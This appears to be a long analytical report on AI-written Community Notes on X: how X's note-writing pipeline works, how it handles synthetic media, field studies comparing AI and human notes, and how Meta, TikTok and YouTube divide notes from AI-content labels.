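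While people rate a note, the Deletion Model checks the results every minute. It uses the number of ratings from different parts of the viewpoint scale, along with the reasons raters selected, to estimate whether the note can still succeed. If success looks unlikely, the Community Writer withdraws the note so that volunteers don't waste time on it. This can happen after only three ratings if the model's confidence is very high, and from the fifth rating a more ordinary confidence threshold applies. A deleted note still counts against the hit rate.

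Because notes can be deleted early, organised raters might be able to make the Community Writer withdraw a note before anyone else has rated it, a risk that Miller and colleagues don't examine. A burst of negative ratings from people who share a viewpoint may not be enough, though, because the model takes viewpoint into account.

If a note remains undecided, the writers can propose a revised version after one hour and again after three, provided it differs meaningfully from the first. The Community Writer also processes a post a second time, after a 45-minute wait, if it first processed the post within 45 minutes of publication. That could help with the missile video, because there may be nothing to cite a few minutes after it goes up, but an hour later a local official or a journalist may have said that the building is intact.

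Nearly every part of this pipeline learns from what raters approved in the past. Approval and accuracy usually go together, but if raters have tended to accept "this is AI-generated" without good evidence, the software will learn to write and accept such notes. The two writers and the Helpfulness Rejector are all versions of Grok, so if one misjudges a video, the others may well do the same.

### Checking the source instead of the pixels

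The Screenshot Rejector is the component that deals most directly with images and video. It receives a high-resolution screenshot of the post and full-page screenshots of every page the draft cites. For a video, it receives several frames taken at intervals. Its instructions specify how closely the post's media must match the source's. If the draft claims that a video is old footage from another event, the cited page must show exactly the same footage.

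That is a strict test for a note on miscaptioned media, and a sensible one, since a writer could otherwise link to an article about a similar-looking explosion. The rejector gives borderline drafts a second chance. If the first query fails a draft, the software asks three more times, and all three must pass it. If each query approves a particular draft with probability p, independently of the others, then:

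chance of passing = p + (1 − p) × p³

A draft that a single query would approve 90 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of approval when the extra queries are counted. If that figure is 20 percent, the extra queries add less than a percentage point. The second chance therefore mostly helps good drafts that the first query rejected by chance.

This method suits synthetic media less well, because there may be no original to match. The lightning video from June 2025 would have been an easy case, because a note could have cited the earlier YouTube upload of the same clip. But a denial from the fire department, like the one that settled the Pentagon hoax, might not show the picture. The paper doesn't explain what the rejector requires in that situation or give a separate error rate for any of the rejectors.

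Miller and colleagues describe no specialised detector of synthetic media in the Community Writer, and no tool for reading provenance signals. They have also released the code, which can be checked for tools the paper leaves out. The closest thing to a detector in the published design is Grok, which can assess the images and video it retrieves. An earlier version, Grok 4.1 Fast, missed nearly half of the synthetic images in the test on pictures from X. Grok 4.20 may be better, and it can also search for evidence.

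According to X, a note submitted by an AI note writer can have at most 280 characters and must link to a source, so a detector's score alone wouldn't qualify. The writer also has to select why the post is misleading. One option is "manipulated media", defined as media that someone has altered, but there is no separate option for media that an AI model made from scratch. Using these tags to count synthetic media will therefore mix it with edited photographs.

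When an AI note writer identifies a fake, it can attach its note to the image or video itself if it has had at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days. The note then appears on matching posts if raters agree it would be helpful on all of them. Twitter introduced image matching for notes after the Pentagon hoax, and this extends that feature to AI note writers.

### Collaborative Notes

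People can only accept or reject what an AI note writer submits, although their ratings may prompt a new version. On 5 February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes, which also let people suggest changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reported that when an eligible contributor requests a note, the request now also prompts Grok to draft one that others can rate and help improve. At first, only top writers could start a Collaborative Note, and only on posts in English, according to Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026). X later lowered the requirement from ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful notes to five more.

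An earlier research project, Supernotes (2025), took a related approach. Its software combined several human-written notes on a post into new versions, then predicted which version would win the broadest agreement. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note 75.2 percent of the time. Unlike a Supernote, a Collaborative Note can start from a request alone, with no existing notes.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The system gathers the post, its replies, any media and any existing notes. Grok assesses whether the post is accurate and checks the sources and media, though here too the paper mentions no specialised detector. Automatic filters reject drafts that look like spam, have an unusual style or seem likely to be inaccurate, and the system tries up to ten times to write one that passes.

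Contributors then rate the draft and can explain in their own words what is wrong with it. Once it has five ratings, the scoring software gives it a status. To decide whether to revise the draft, the system checks whether the story has changed, whether any suggestions are worth adopting, and whether the new text would differ enough to justify replacing the old. It replaces a Not Helpful version fairly readily, but needs a strong reason to replace a Helpful one. Contributors learn whether it used their suggestions. The status locks if nothing changes for two weeks.

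Some suggestions add information that a model could not get from the pixels alone. One contributor pointed out that a video was from October 2024, not 2026, and named the person who made it. Another complained that none of the cited sources showed the picture in the post, which is the same problem the Screenshot Rejector is meant to catch.

Many other suggestions are of little use. De and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort about 10,500 suggestions from the first three months. About 40 percent challenged a claim in the note, 21 percent commented on Community Notes policy, often saying only that no note was needed, and nearly 5 percent objected to AI writing notes at all. To estimate which suggestions the system had adopted, the researchers gave Grok the same prompt that X uses. Grok classified 37.7 percent of criticisms of sources as adopted in the next version, compared with 1.2 percent of personal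 opinions.

A revised note also has to collect its ratings again, because every new version counts as a new note. Only 40.9 percent of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Half of all Collaborative Notes had five raters or fewer, even when De and colleagues counted everyone who had rated any version.

Five ratings are almost certainly too few. In the earlier simplified example of the bridging algorithm, the global mean was 0.2, so a note that every rater found helpful would have an average surplus of 0.8. With five ratings, the pull towards zero would reduce its score to 0.8 × 5/14, or 0.29, well below the threshold of 0.40. The note would need nine ratings to reach that threshold. Miller and colleagues put the practical minimum for any note at about ten. This probably explains much of why only 1.8 percent of Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status.

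De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version of a note to the next, and using people who rated both to estimate how the other raters would have responded to the change. That seems reasonable for a small edit, but it would be riskier if the revision changed the note's main claim, for example from "this video is old" to "this video is AI-generated".

### When a note can cost a creator money

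Notes don't usually lead X to act against a post or its author. But on 3 March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their share of advertising and subscription revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. He said X would identify violations through "any post with a Community Note" or through metadata and other signals from generative AI tools (404 Media, 2026).

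The rule therefore has two separate triggers, a note and a machine-read signal. The signal can work even if no volunteer recognises the fake.

The rule also covered only videos of armed conflict posted by people in the revenue-sharing programme, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). It did not cover an AI-generated photograph of the same missile strike or real footage of an older war. Even when the rule applied, the video itself could stay up.

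Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, looked at how much the first trigger would catch. In the early days of the war, they found 11 posts with a Helpful note about unlabelled or misleading AI-generated media, with a combined total of more than 36 million views. They also found at least 38 proposed notes that hadn't reached Helpful status, on posts with a combined 47 million views. If X acts only on Helpful notes, as they assume, posts that drew more than half of the views in their sample would have gone unpunished. Their sample includes images as well as videos, so it doesn't match the rule exactly.

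All the accounts that had posted misleading war footage with notes rated Helpful had blue ticks, which made them eligible for payments. One belonged to a businessman who had shared an AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored Bier's invitation to label it.

Little is known about how X enforced the rule. X didn't explain in its announcement who would confirm that a video was synthetic before the payments stopped, or whether a creator could appeal. Both matter because, if an AI note writer mistook authentic footage for a fake, the raters would be the main protection against an undeserved suspension. The rule also gave creators a financial reason to ask their followers to vote a note down, a tactic people had already used on X when no money was directly at stake.

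Creators could avoid the penalty by disclosing their use of AI. In early March X introduced a "Made with AI" label, which Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) described as optional. It launched alongside a label for paid partnerships, according to EMARKETER's *X adds paid partnership labels for creators*. Social Media Today noted that X was already watermarking images and videos from its Grok chatbot.

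Within weeks, some users found the label on posts where they hadn't added it. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) attributed this to a system that detects attached images generated or edited with AI. This is the clearest case of X automating the detection of synthetic media, and it is separate from note writing. It is unclear how much the system relies on metadata and how much on pixel analysis, which greatly affects the errors to expect.

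The penalty lasted about six months in its original form. In August 2026, X announced the end of Creator Revenue Sharing, with a final payout in September (Chowdhury, 2026, *X ends creator revenue share program; Final payout coming in September*). Its replacement, Original Content Rewards, pays for original posts and has stricter rules on AI and conflict, according to *New rules revealed* (Pavithran). It is unclear whether a Community Note can still trigger a 90-day suspension under the new programme.

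## What have machine-written notes changed, and do they help with synthetic media?

X now shows nearly twice as many notes as it did before it allowed AI note writers, and its own AI writes more than half of them. Raters tend to like machine-written notes, but the only field study to examine notes on AI-generated content separately found no clear preference for machine-written ones.

### More notes, but fewer from people

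AI note writers wrote 11 percent of Helpful notes in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts were writing 50.3 percent by May.

In June 2026 the Community Writer alone wrote 52 percent. Its developers, Miller and colleagues, found that the number of Helpful notes per day grew by 86 percent between the four weeks before the first AI note writer started and the four weeks to 20 September 2026.

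This output only partly comes on top of what people write, though they call it additive. Suppose people wrote 100 Helpful notes a day before the change, so that the total a year later was 186. X's own accounts wrote 55 percent of Helpful notes in September 2026, according to *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (DiResta and Mantzarlis, 2026). That leaves at most 84 a day for everyone else, including other people's AI note writers, so human contributors were producing at least 16 percent fewer Helpful notes than a year earlier.

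AI note writers may not have caused the fall. Indicator describes research that found note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all declined in the three months after Grok's launch, before X admitted any AI note writers. Some people may have started asking Grok instead. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by a US think tank, found no sign that AI writers were displacing human writers, whose output held at roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. But its data ends in March 2026, before AI writers' share of Helpful notes reached half.

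People and machines still largely cover different posts. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42 percent had no note from a person and 30 percent had none from a machine, which leaves 28 percent with both. The 30 percent is good evidence that people are still needed, because it excludes even posts where the Community Writer submitted a note and then deleted it.

The 42 percent is harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues take it to mean that contributors saw the AI's note, found it helpful and decided not to write their own. Some of them might have written one if the AI's note had not been there. Excluding notes it later deleted, the Community Writer's note came first on 60 percent of the posts where someone else also proposed one. X could measure how much the Community Writer adds by keeping it off a random sample of posts and counting how many still get a Helpful note.

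### A field test against human writers

The most careful comparison of human and machine-written notes is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). The two MIT researchers ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used a version of Grok to search for evidence, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and write it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. They evaluated their own software, and both have written a paper with members of X's team, but they published their code and used X's public data.

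Raters across the political spectrum rated AI notes helpful more often than human notes. Among raters near the middle of X's viewpoint scale, an average of 89.6 percent rated an AI note helpful, compared with 76.8 percent for a human note. The figures were 79.6 and 68.1 percent for raters on the left, and 73.1 and 67.5 percent for those on the right. Yet only 13.07 percent of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02 percent of the human notes.

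Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. An AI note writer can't see a post until enough users have questioned it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. The bridging algorithm's nine ghost ratings lower a note's score more when it has fewer ratings. If the ratings on two notes both exceeded the model's other predictions by an average of 0.5, a note with 51 ratings would score about 0.43, enough to pass the threshold of 0.40, while a note with 22 would score about 0.35 and stay hidden.

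Among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the gap almost disappeared, with 21.6 percent of AI notes and 22.8 percent of human notes reaching Helpful status. Only 12 percent of the AI notes had such a match, but the result supports the researchers' explanation. It also suggests that AI notes are about as likely to be published as human notes written at the same time. In the full sample, raters found fewer of the AI notes Not Helpful, at 1.1 percent compared with 4.1 percent of the human notes.

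Direct comparisons also point to a small advantage for AI notes. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated them the same 71 percent of the time. When the ratings differed, the person favoured the AI note 54.4 percent of the time. But when Li and Bakker compared the notes' overall scores and gave every post equal weight, the AI note scored higher only 46.4 percent of the time.

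When selecting reasons for their ratings, raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources (58.2 percent, compared with 51.2 percent for human notes) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. They were also more likely to say that an AI note was not needed, often because the software had taken a joke or satire literally. This is a weakness for synthetic media, because many AI-generated images are jokes. In about a quarter of the less favourable ratings, raters called the note incorrect, whether AI or a human had written it.

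None of these figures measures accuracy directly. Raters could see that a machine had written a note, and they may have judged it partly by its tone and the reputation of its sources, but a neutral, well-sourced note can still be wrong about a picture.

### Little advantage on AI-generated content

Li and Bakker also broke down the ratings by subject and by type of media. The next table shows how many points higher AI notes scored than human notes among raters near the middle of the viewpoint scale, where 0 means not helpful and 100 means helpful. I calculated the intervals from the published standard errors.

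| Type of post | Advantage of AI notes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10.4 | 8.6 to 12.2 |
| Health and medicine | 17.0 | 7.2 to 26.8 |
| Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | 14.5 | 6.3 to 22.7 |
| Politics and elections | 11.3 | 7.6 to 15.0 |
| Wars and geopolitics | 7.4 | 3.1 to 11.7 |
| AI-generated content | 3.1 | −4.3 to 10.5 |
| Text only | 12.7 | 8.6 to 16.8 |
| With images | 10.8 | 7.9 to 13.7 |
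| With video | 8.6 | 6.1 to 11.1 |

On AI-generated content, machine-written notes had a small advantage over human ones, which could easily be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence on whether they help with synthetic media, and it gives little reason to think they are better.

This evidence is thin, though. The shares that Li and Bakker report imply that only about 70 posts fell into this category. The interval is wide and barely includes the average advantage for all posts, so AI notes could do as well here as elsewhere.

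The category also leaves out a lot of synthetic media. A language model assigned each post to exactly one subject and was given the text and some context but not the picture, so it could easily have classed an AI-generated video of a missile strike under wars and geopolitics. The posts it classed as AI-generated content were probably those whose text or context made the use of AI obvious. Li and Bakker also excluded notes attached to an image or video itself, which would have been among the most relevant.

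Li and Bakker say the result was weak because recognising AI-generated content often takes specialised tools, which their software did not have. They suggest adding reverse image search and a reader for Google's SynthID watermark. The software's design supports their explanation. Its writing model received only a thumbnail of each video, and its search model looked for sources that confirmed or contradicted the post. Such a search works well for a false claim about a vaccine, which health agencies have probably addressed already, but for a video made an hour ago it may find nothing except the account that first uploaded it.

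People seem better at finding that account. They cited posts on X in 18.7 percent of their notes, compared with 4.2 percent for the AI, and such links often led to the original source of a claim or of the media. (People also linked to Grok's answers more often than the AI did, in 2.6 percent of notes compared with 0.4 percent.)

When the AI writer skipped a post about AI-generated content because it found too little evidence, a person wrote a note 73 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for all subjects combined. Some of those human notes may have been guesses, since only 12 percent of all the posts skipped for this reason got a human note that became Helpful. Still, the pattern suggests that people had evidence the software could not find, or were willing to judge the content by how it looked.

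A more favourable explanation for the small advantage is that human notes on synthetic media may already be fairly good, leaving the AI less room to improve on them. That would fit the CONVEX data, in which raters reached verdicts on AI-generated video more often than on miscaptioned video.

AI note writers could also help by covering more synthetic media, even if their notes are no better. AI-generated content made up 3.3 to 5.8 percent of the posts on which Li and Bakker's writer submitted notes, compared with 0.5 percent of a sample of posts that had only human notes. Video made up 49.1 percent of posts with a note from their AI alone, compared with 26.4 percent of those with only human notes. One likely reason is that AI note writers work from users' requests, and people may be especially likely to ask for help when they suspect that a video is fake.

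The R Street Institute found a similar difference. AI note writers marked 39.4 percent of their notes as concerning "manipulated media", compared with 13.3 percent for human writers. The AI writers also selected most of the other reasons more often, but by much smaller margins. The tag covers edited photographs as well as synthetic media, and it records only what the writer believed, so it isn't evidence that the notes were right.

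Other breakdowns are less helpful because they go by subject, not by type of media. Miller and colleagues sort Helpful notes into ten topics, and R Street compares success rates by subjects such as war and politics. The Community Writer has better media tools than Li and Bakker's writer did, including the Screenshot Rejector, so it may do better on synthetic media, but X has not published a result that would show this.

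Machines can also discredit authentic footage. In October 2025, a draft note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The note never became Helpful, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared. Raters can keep a bad note off a post, but contributors can still see the draft and copy it. AI note writers have greatly increased the number of drafts.

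### Why the published success rates differ

Estimates of the success rate of AI notes range from 9 to 89 percent, mostly because studies count different things.

| Study | Period | Which notes it counts | Barely rated and deleted notes | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | One AI writer's notes, and human notes on the same posts | Includes barely rated notes; no adjustment for deletion | 13.1% | 18.0% |
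| R Street Institute, Helpful rate | Sept 2025–Mar 2026 | All notes | Includes barely rated notes; no adjustment for deletion | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute, "verdict success rate" | Sept 2025–Mar 2026 | Only notes rated Helpful or Not Helpful | Leaves out notes without a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| De and colleagues | Feb–May 2026 | All notes except Collaborative Notes | Includes barely rated notes; no adjustment for deletion | 14.1% | 9.0% |
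| Miller and colleagues, Community Writer | June 2026 | Posts on which it submitted a note | Includes both | 9.1% | – |
| Miller and colleagues, human writers | June 2026 | Notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings | Leaves out most barely rated notes | – | 10.4% |

The 9.1 percent is based on the Community Writer's combined results across all its feeds, with 3,637 successes from 40,050 submissions. DiResta and Mantzarlis also get about 9 percent when they include deleted notes.

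The success rates for human notes differ mainly because the studies look at different posts. R Street counted 423,915 notes, including human notes on obscure posts and cryptocurrency scams. About 18 percent of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, which AI note writers cannot do. Excluding those would raise the human success rate to at most 10.8 percent. Li and Bakker looked only at posts that users had questioned and their AI had chosen. Human notes on those posts succeeded 18.0 percent of the time, the same rate as R Street's AI writers. Much of the AI's apparent two-to-one lead in R Street's data therefore probably comes from choosing better posts to write notes on, which is useful but doesn't make the notes themselves better.

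The R Street Institute introduced the verdict success rate because most notes never get enough ratings, and it wanted to measure quality separately from that shortage. The formula is:

verdict success rate = Helpful / (Helpful + Not Helpful)

By this measure, Li and Bakker's AI would have scored 92 percent and the human writers 81 percent, even though a smaller share of the AI's notes reached the public. But the measure covers only notes that had a verdict, which R Street's figures imply were about 20 percent of AI notes and 13 percent of human notes. The institute argues that X could nearly double the number of corrections people see by directing raters to writers with a high verdict success rate. That assumes the undecided notes are about as good as the decided ones, but some are undecided because raters on one side wouldn't support them.

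Deleting notes can also inflate an AI note writer's measured success. If a writer submits 100 notes, of which 9 become Helpful, 6 are heading for Not Helpful and 85 stay undecided, its Helpful rate is 9 percent and its verdict success rate is 60 percent. If it then deletes 4 of the 6 bad notes and 36 of the undecided ones, a researcher who counts only the remaining notes will get rates of 15 and 82 percent, even though the public sees the same 9 notes. R Street did not adjust for this, so its 88.8 percent may be too high if some of the writers were already deleting notes in that period.

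Comparing writers within one period avoids some of these problems. In June, the Community Writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of Helpful ones, so its notes succeeded about 1.6 times as often as everyone else's. In R Street's earlier data, AI notes succeeded twice as often as human ones. Both ratios could reflect better writing, a better choice of posts, or both.

The strongest result for AI notes is that they take up little of the raters' time. The Community Writer produced 52 percent of Helpful notes with 22 percent of all ratings, nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as everyone else. The R Street Institute (2026) likewise found that AI writers used 304 ratings per Helpful note, compared with 908 for people. Part of the Community Writer's saving comes from deleting weak notes before they attract more ratings. This saving helps the volunteers, but it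 is not evidence that the notes are accurate.

The best human writers still get a far higher share of their notes rated Helpful than AI writers do. In an early ranking in Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, the leading AI account had 174 Helpful notes out of 1,143 (15 percent), while one person had 53 out of 69 (77 percent). The AI account ranked first because it wrote many more notes.

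### Collaborative Notes rarely reach the public

Collaborative Notes have done much worse than other notes. De and colleagues found a 1.8 percent success rate in data covering 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, from February to early May 2026. At most about 3 percent of the posts got a Helpful note this way, assuming that the 1.8 percent refers to versions and that every successful version was on a different post.

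The main problem is that Collaborative Notes get too few ratings. The median Collaborative Note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. Its raters were also more politically polarised than usual, which makes agreement harder. They were much more experienced too, having given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes.

Contributors' suggestions seem to improve the drafts. On average, the last version of a note scored higher than the first. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because X replaces poorly rated drafts more readily, and a draft that scored badly by chance will usually be followed by one that scores better. But suggestions that challenged a claim in the draft were associated with larger gains even after De and colleagues controlled for the starting score, though they had only 285 revisions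 to analyze.

Collaborative Notes also cover posts that other notes miss. About 77 percent of the posts had no other proposed note, and 66 percent of those with a Helpful Collaborative Note had no other Helpful note. But at the reported success rate, that is at most about 230 posts in three months.

### Who controls the notes?

For most of the programme's first year with AI, outsiders did not know that X itself was running most of the highest-output accounts. In May 2026, Indicator wrote that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". X's role became clear in the autumn, when its engineers published their paper and code.

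DiResta and Mantzarlis reported that six accounts run by X wrote more than 90 percent of all AI notes in September. They argue that Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, but X has taken back much of that power. They acknowledge that human raters still have to approve the notes, and that X's notes may succeed because they are better. But they point out that X can afford to draft tens of thousands of notes with its own models, while an outsider has to pay for access to Grok or to posts on X, which are among the most useful sources.

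DiResta runs a rival AI note writer, and so has a stake in this dispute but also first-hand knowledge of the obstacles. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the software has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an election official has already said. Looking up the same statement on X costs money, and DiResta says other people get paid to post the lies that the notes correct.

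X's defence is that its writer has no special privileges. Miller and colleagues stress that it uses only the public interface, under the same admission test, quotas and scoring as other AI note writers, and that its code is open. Most importantly, the raters decide what appears. When Indicator asked about the growing role of AI in May, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", and cited the rising number of them on display. But that number also rises when machines submit more notes, so it supports his claim less than it seems to.

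Both sides can be right, because X can follow the same rules as everyone else and still have far greater resources. One rule also favours X. Developers may not use X's interface or content to train or fine-tune a foundation model, but one of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok that X has trained further on Community Notes data.

Raters are a real but limited check on X. They can reject a note, and contributors can write a competing one, but raters can't approve a correction that nobody has proposed. X's software now selects many of the posts that get a draft and writes those drafts. In principle, that includes posts with images and videos made by X's own Grok, where the company has an interest in what the note says. I know of no evidence that the Community Writer treats those posts differently. Researchers could test this by comparing its notes on Grok's media with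 its notes on media from other companies' generators.

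## How have other platforms and fact-checking organisations divided the work?

Meta, TikTok and YouTube also run community notes and label AI-generated media, but they seem to keep the two systems separate. Volunteers write notes to correct a post's claims, while uploaders and software label media as AI-generated. Meta does not penalise posts that receive notes, and Silverman and Mantzarlis describe X's use of notes to enforce a rule on AI media as unique.

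The table compares the main arrangements. Its entries on labels are based on *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the platforms' rules in August 2026.

| | Community notes | AI labels | Likeness tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they operate | Meta's apps, TikTok, YouTube | Meta's apps, TikTok, YouTube | TikTok, YouTube |
| Who spots the item | Contributors, sometimes after a user's request | The uploader, or software that reads the file | Software that searches for a person's likeness |
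| What software decides | Whether raters who usually disagree have agreed | Whether the file came from an AI tool | Which videos may imitate that person |
| What people decide | What to write and how to rate it | Whether to disclose the use of AI | Whether to report the video |
| What users see | A short text with the post | A label on the post or in its description | Nothing, unless the platform acts on the report |

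### Meta's notes in the United States

Meta announced in January 2025 that volunteers would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States. Contributors must be adults with an account more than six months old. Their notes can be up to 500 characters long and must link to a source. Raters can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful", and their ratings count only once they have submitted ten. Software shows raters notes on recent and fast-spreading posts first, because those corrections could still reach many people.

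According to Meta, a note doesn't limit a post's reach. The post's author can't remove the note but can ask different contributors to review it, and it stays up during the review. Meta also notifies some of the people who reposted or commented before the note appeared, which makes up for a little of the delay.

Meta reports that by September 2026 its Community Notes programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes, and that more than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July alone. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only about one published note for every 28 contributors. Many contributors may only rate notes, so the ratio is a poor measure of quality. Mündges also worries that people will stop writing if their notes never appear, though on X that effect was small. In 2025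 Meta said it had published only 6 percent of the notes people had written, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*.

Meta also says it adds notes to twice as many posts a day as it labelled under the professional fact-checking programme that notes replaced. But few of the posts that professionals check get a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5 percent of those on X. AFP didn't check the same posts on both platforms, and Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

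For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis collected 6,519 Helpful notes from the month before the November 2026 midterm elections, between 119 and 369 a day. About a quarter were on US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let its fact-checkers flag, so switching to notes closed that gap. But many notes added unnecessary context or an opinion instead of checking a fact.

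That collection exists only because Mantzarlis found a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard, which links to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Meta had told its Oversight Board that it planned to publish the kinds of data X does, including every rating and each note's status history, but it had not done so by November. Without the unpublished notes and the ratings, outsiders can't measure how long raters take, how often a good note fails or whether organised groups are voting notes down. Someone could still make a first estimate of how many published notes concern synthetic media by sorting them by type of media, as Chrysidis and colleagues did for X.

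### Fact-checkers in other countries

In many other countries, Meta still relies on professional organisations to research posts and judge their accuracy. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cites press reports that Meta renewed these organisations' contracts for 2026 with less money.

On 9 September 2026 Meta began signing up contributors in 16 Latin American countries. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported that the public can't see their notes during the test and that fact-checkers carry on as before. Meta intends to publish notes there and move away from fact-checkers once it is confident that the system works, but it has given no date.

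The Board had serious doubts about notes as the main answer to harmful misinformation, because they appear late, are few in number and depend on reliable sources elsewhere. It advised Meta to leave out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until it could show that it protects contributors' identities, and not to introduce notes during a crisis or long conflict. In its formal reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promised in June to implement the Board's recommendation "in part". Venezuela is on the test list, although the Board had named it that spring as the scene of a crisis in 2026. A test without public notes carries less risk than a launch, but people there are already giving Meta a record of what they write and how they rate notes.

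In September, the Oversight Board urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside Community Notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). One practical reason to keep both is that volunteers use professionals' work. Of the 49 notes on AI-generated media from the Iran war that Silverman and Mantzarlis examined on X, 21 cited a fact-checking site. If Meta's funding for fact-checkers keeps shrinking, contributors will have fewer such articles to link to.

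When the Board asked for comments, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers. A platform could publish their notes automatically, give their ratings more weight, or have them check one another's notes. Automatic publication would remove the wait for raters. It would also drop the rule that people with different viewpoints must agree, even though platforms adopted notes partly because of complaints that professional fact-checkers were biased. Giving fact-checkers' ratings more weight would depart less from that rule, but a note would still have to wait for other raters.

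### A reported video that nobody reviewed

In June 2025, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook account posted a 23-second AI-generated video of damaged buildings with the text "Live now - Haifa". The account claimed to be a news outlet, but someone in the Philippines ran it. The video drew more than 700,000 views, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*.

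Several users reported the post. Meta didn't review it and its fact-checking partners didn't assess it, TechSpot reported. Yet Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) acknowledges that the clip appears to be the same as one that independent fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated. Nobody applied that finding to this copy. Meta's notes system already uses software to find copies, so the failure had little to do with how hard the video was to detect.

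Meta then decided that the video did not break its misinformation rules, and left it up without a label. A user appealed, and the Oversight Board took the case in November 2025. In March 2026, about nine months after the war, the Board overturned Meta's decision not to add a "High Risk AI" label and asked for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content (*Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*).

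Two more cases followed on 17 September 2026. The Board told Meta to remove two deepfakes from Facebook, one of a councillor in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner, and issued nine recommendations, according to Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. It also wants Meta to prioritise AI content that users report, according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. That would have helped with the Haifa video if the software sorting the reports could tell which ones concerned AI. The Board wanted the councillor video removed because it contained hate speech against refugees, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. An authentic recording of the same words could have broken the same rule, so proving the video was synthetic would not have settled that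 case by itself.

### TikTok and YouTube

YouTube announced its notes trial in June 2024, and TikTok announced its version, Footnotes, in April 2025. Lloyd and colleagues found that both companies say they use X's open-source algorithm, but neither publishes its code or data. The researchers tried to become contributors, but neither company gave them access. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of these notes concern synthetic media or how long they take to appear.

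TikTok still pays more than a dozen fact-checking organisations, including AFP, to check videos in several countries. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reported that TikTok has also required creators for several years to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Its software adds a label when someone used TikTok's own AI effects or when the file has C2PA metadata, a signed record of how the file was made. Instagram reads similar signals, but its rule requires creators to disclose only realistic video and audio, not images.

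YouTube reads C2PA metadata too, and in May 2026 it added an internal detection system whose workings it hasn't described. Creators can remove a label that came from this system, but not one based on a more reliable signal. This is sensible because honest creators can correct a wrong guess about their own footage, though creators who want to deceive people might remove correct labels the same way. Labelled videos keep their place in recommendations and their advertising income, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, so a wrong label costs an honest creator little money.

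Where a label appears also matters. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that TikTok and X show all their AI labels directly on the post. In their data, 40 percent of Instagram's labels and 18 percent of YouTube's appeared only in the description, which a viewer has to tap at least once to see. An earlier study of 12,315 videos, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, found that YouTube Shorts applied more labels than TikTok but didn't disclose where the labels came from.

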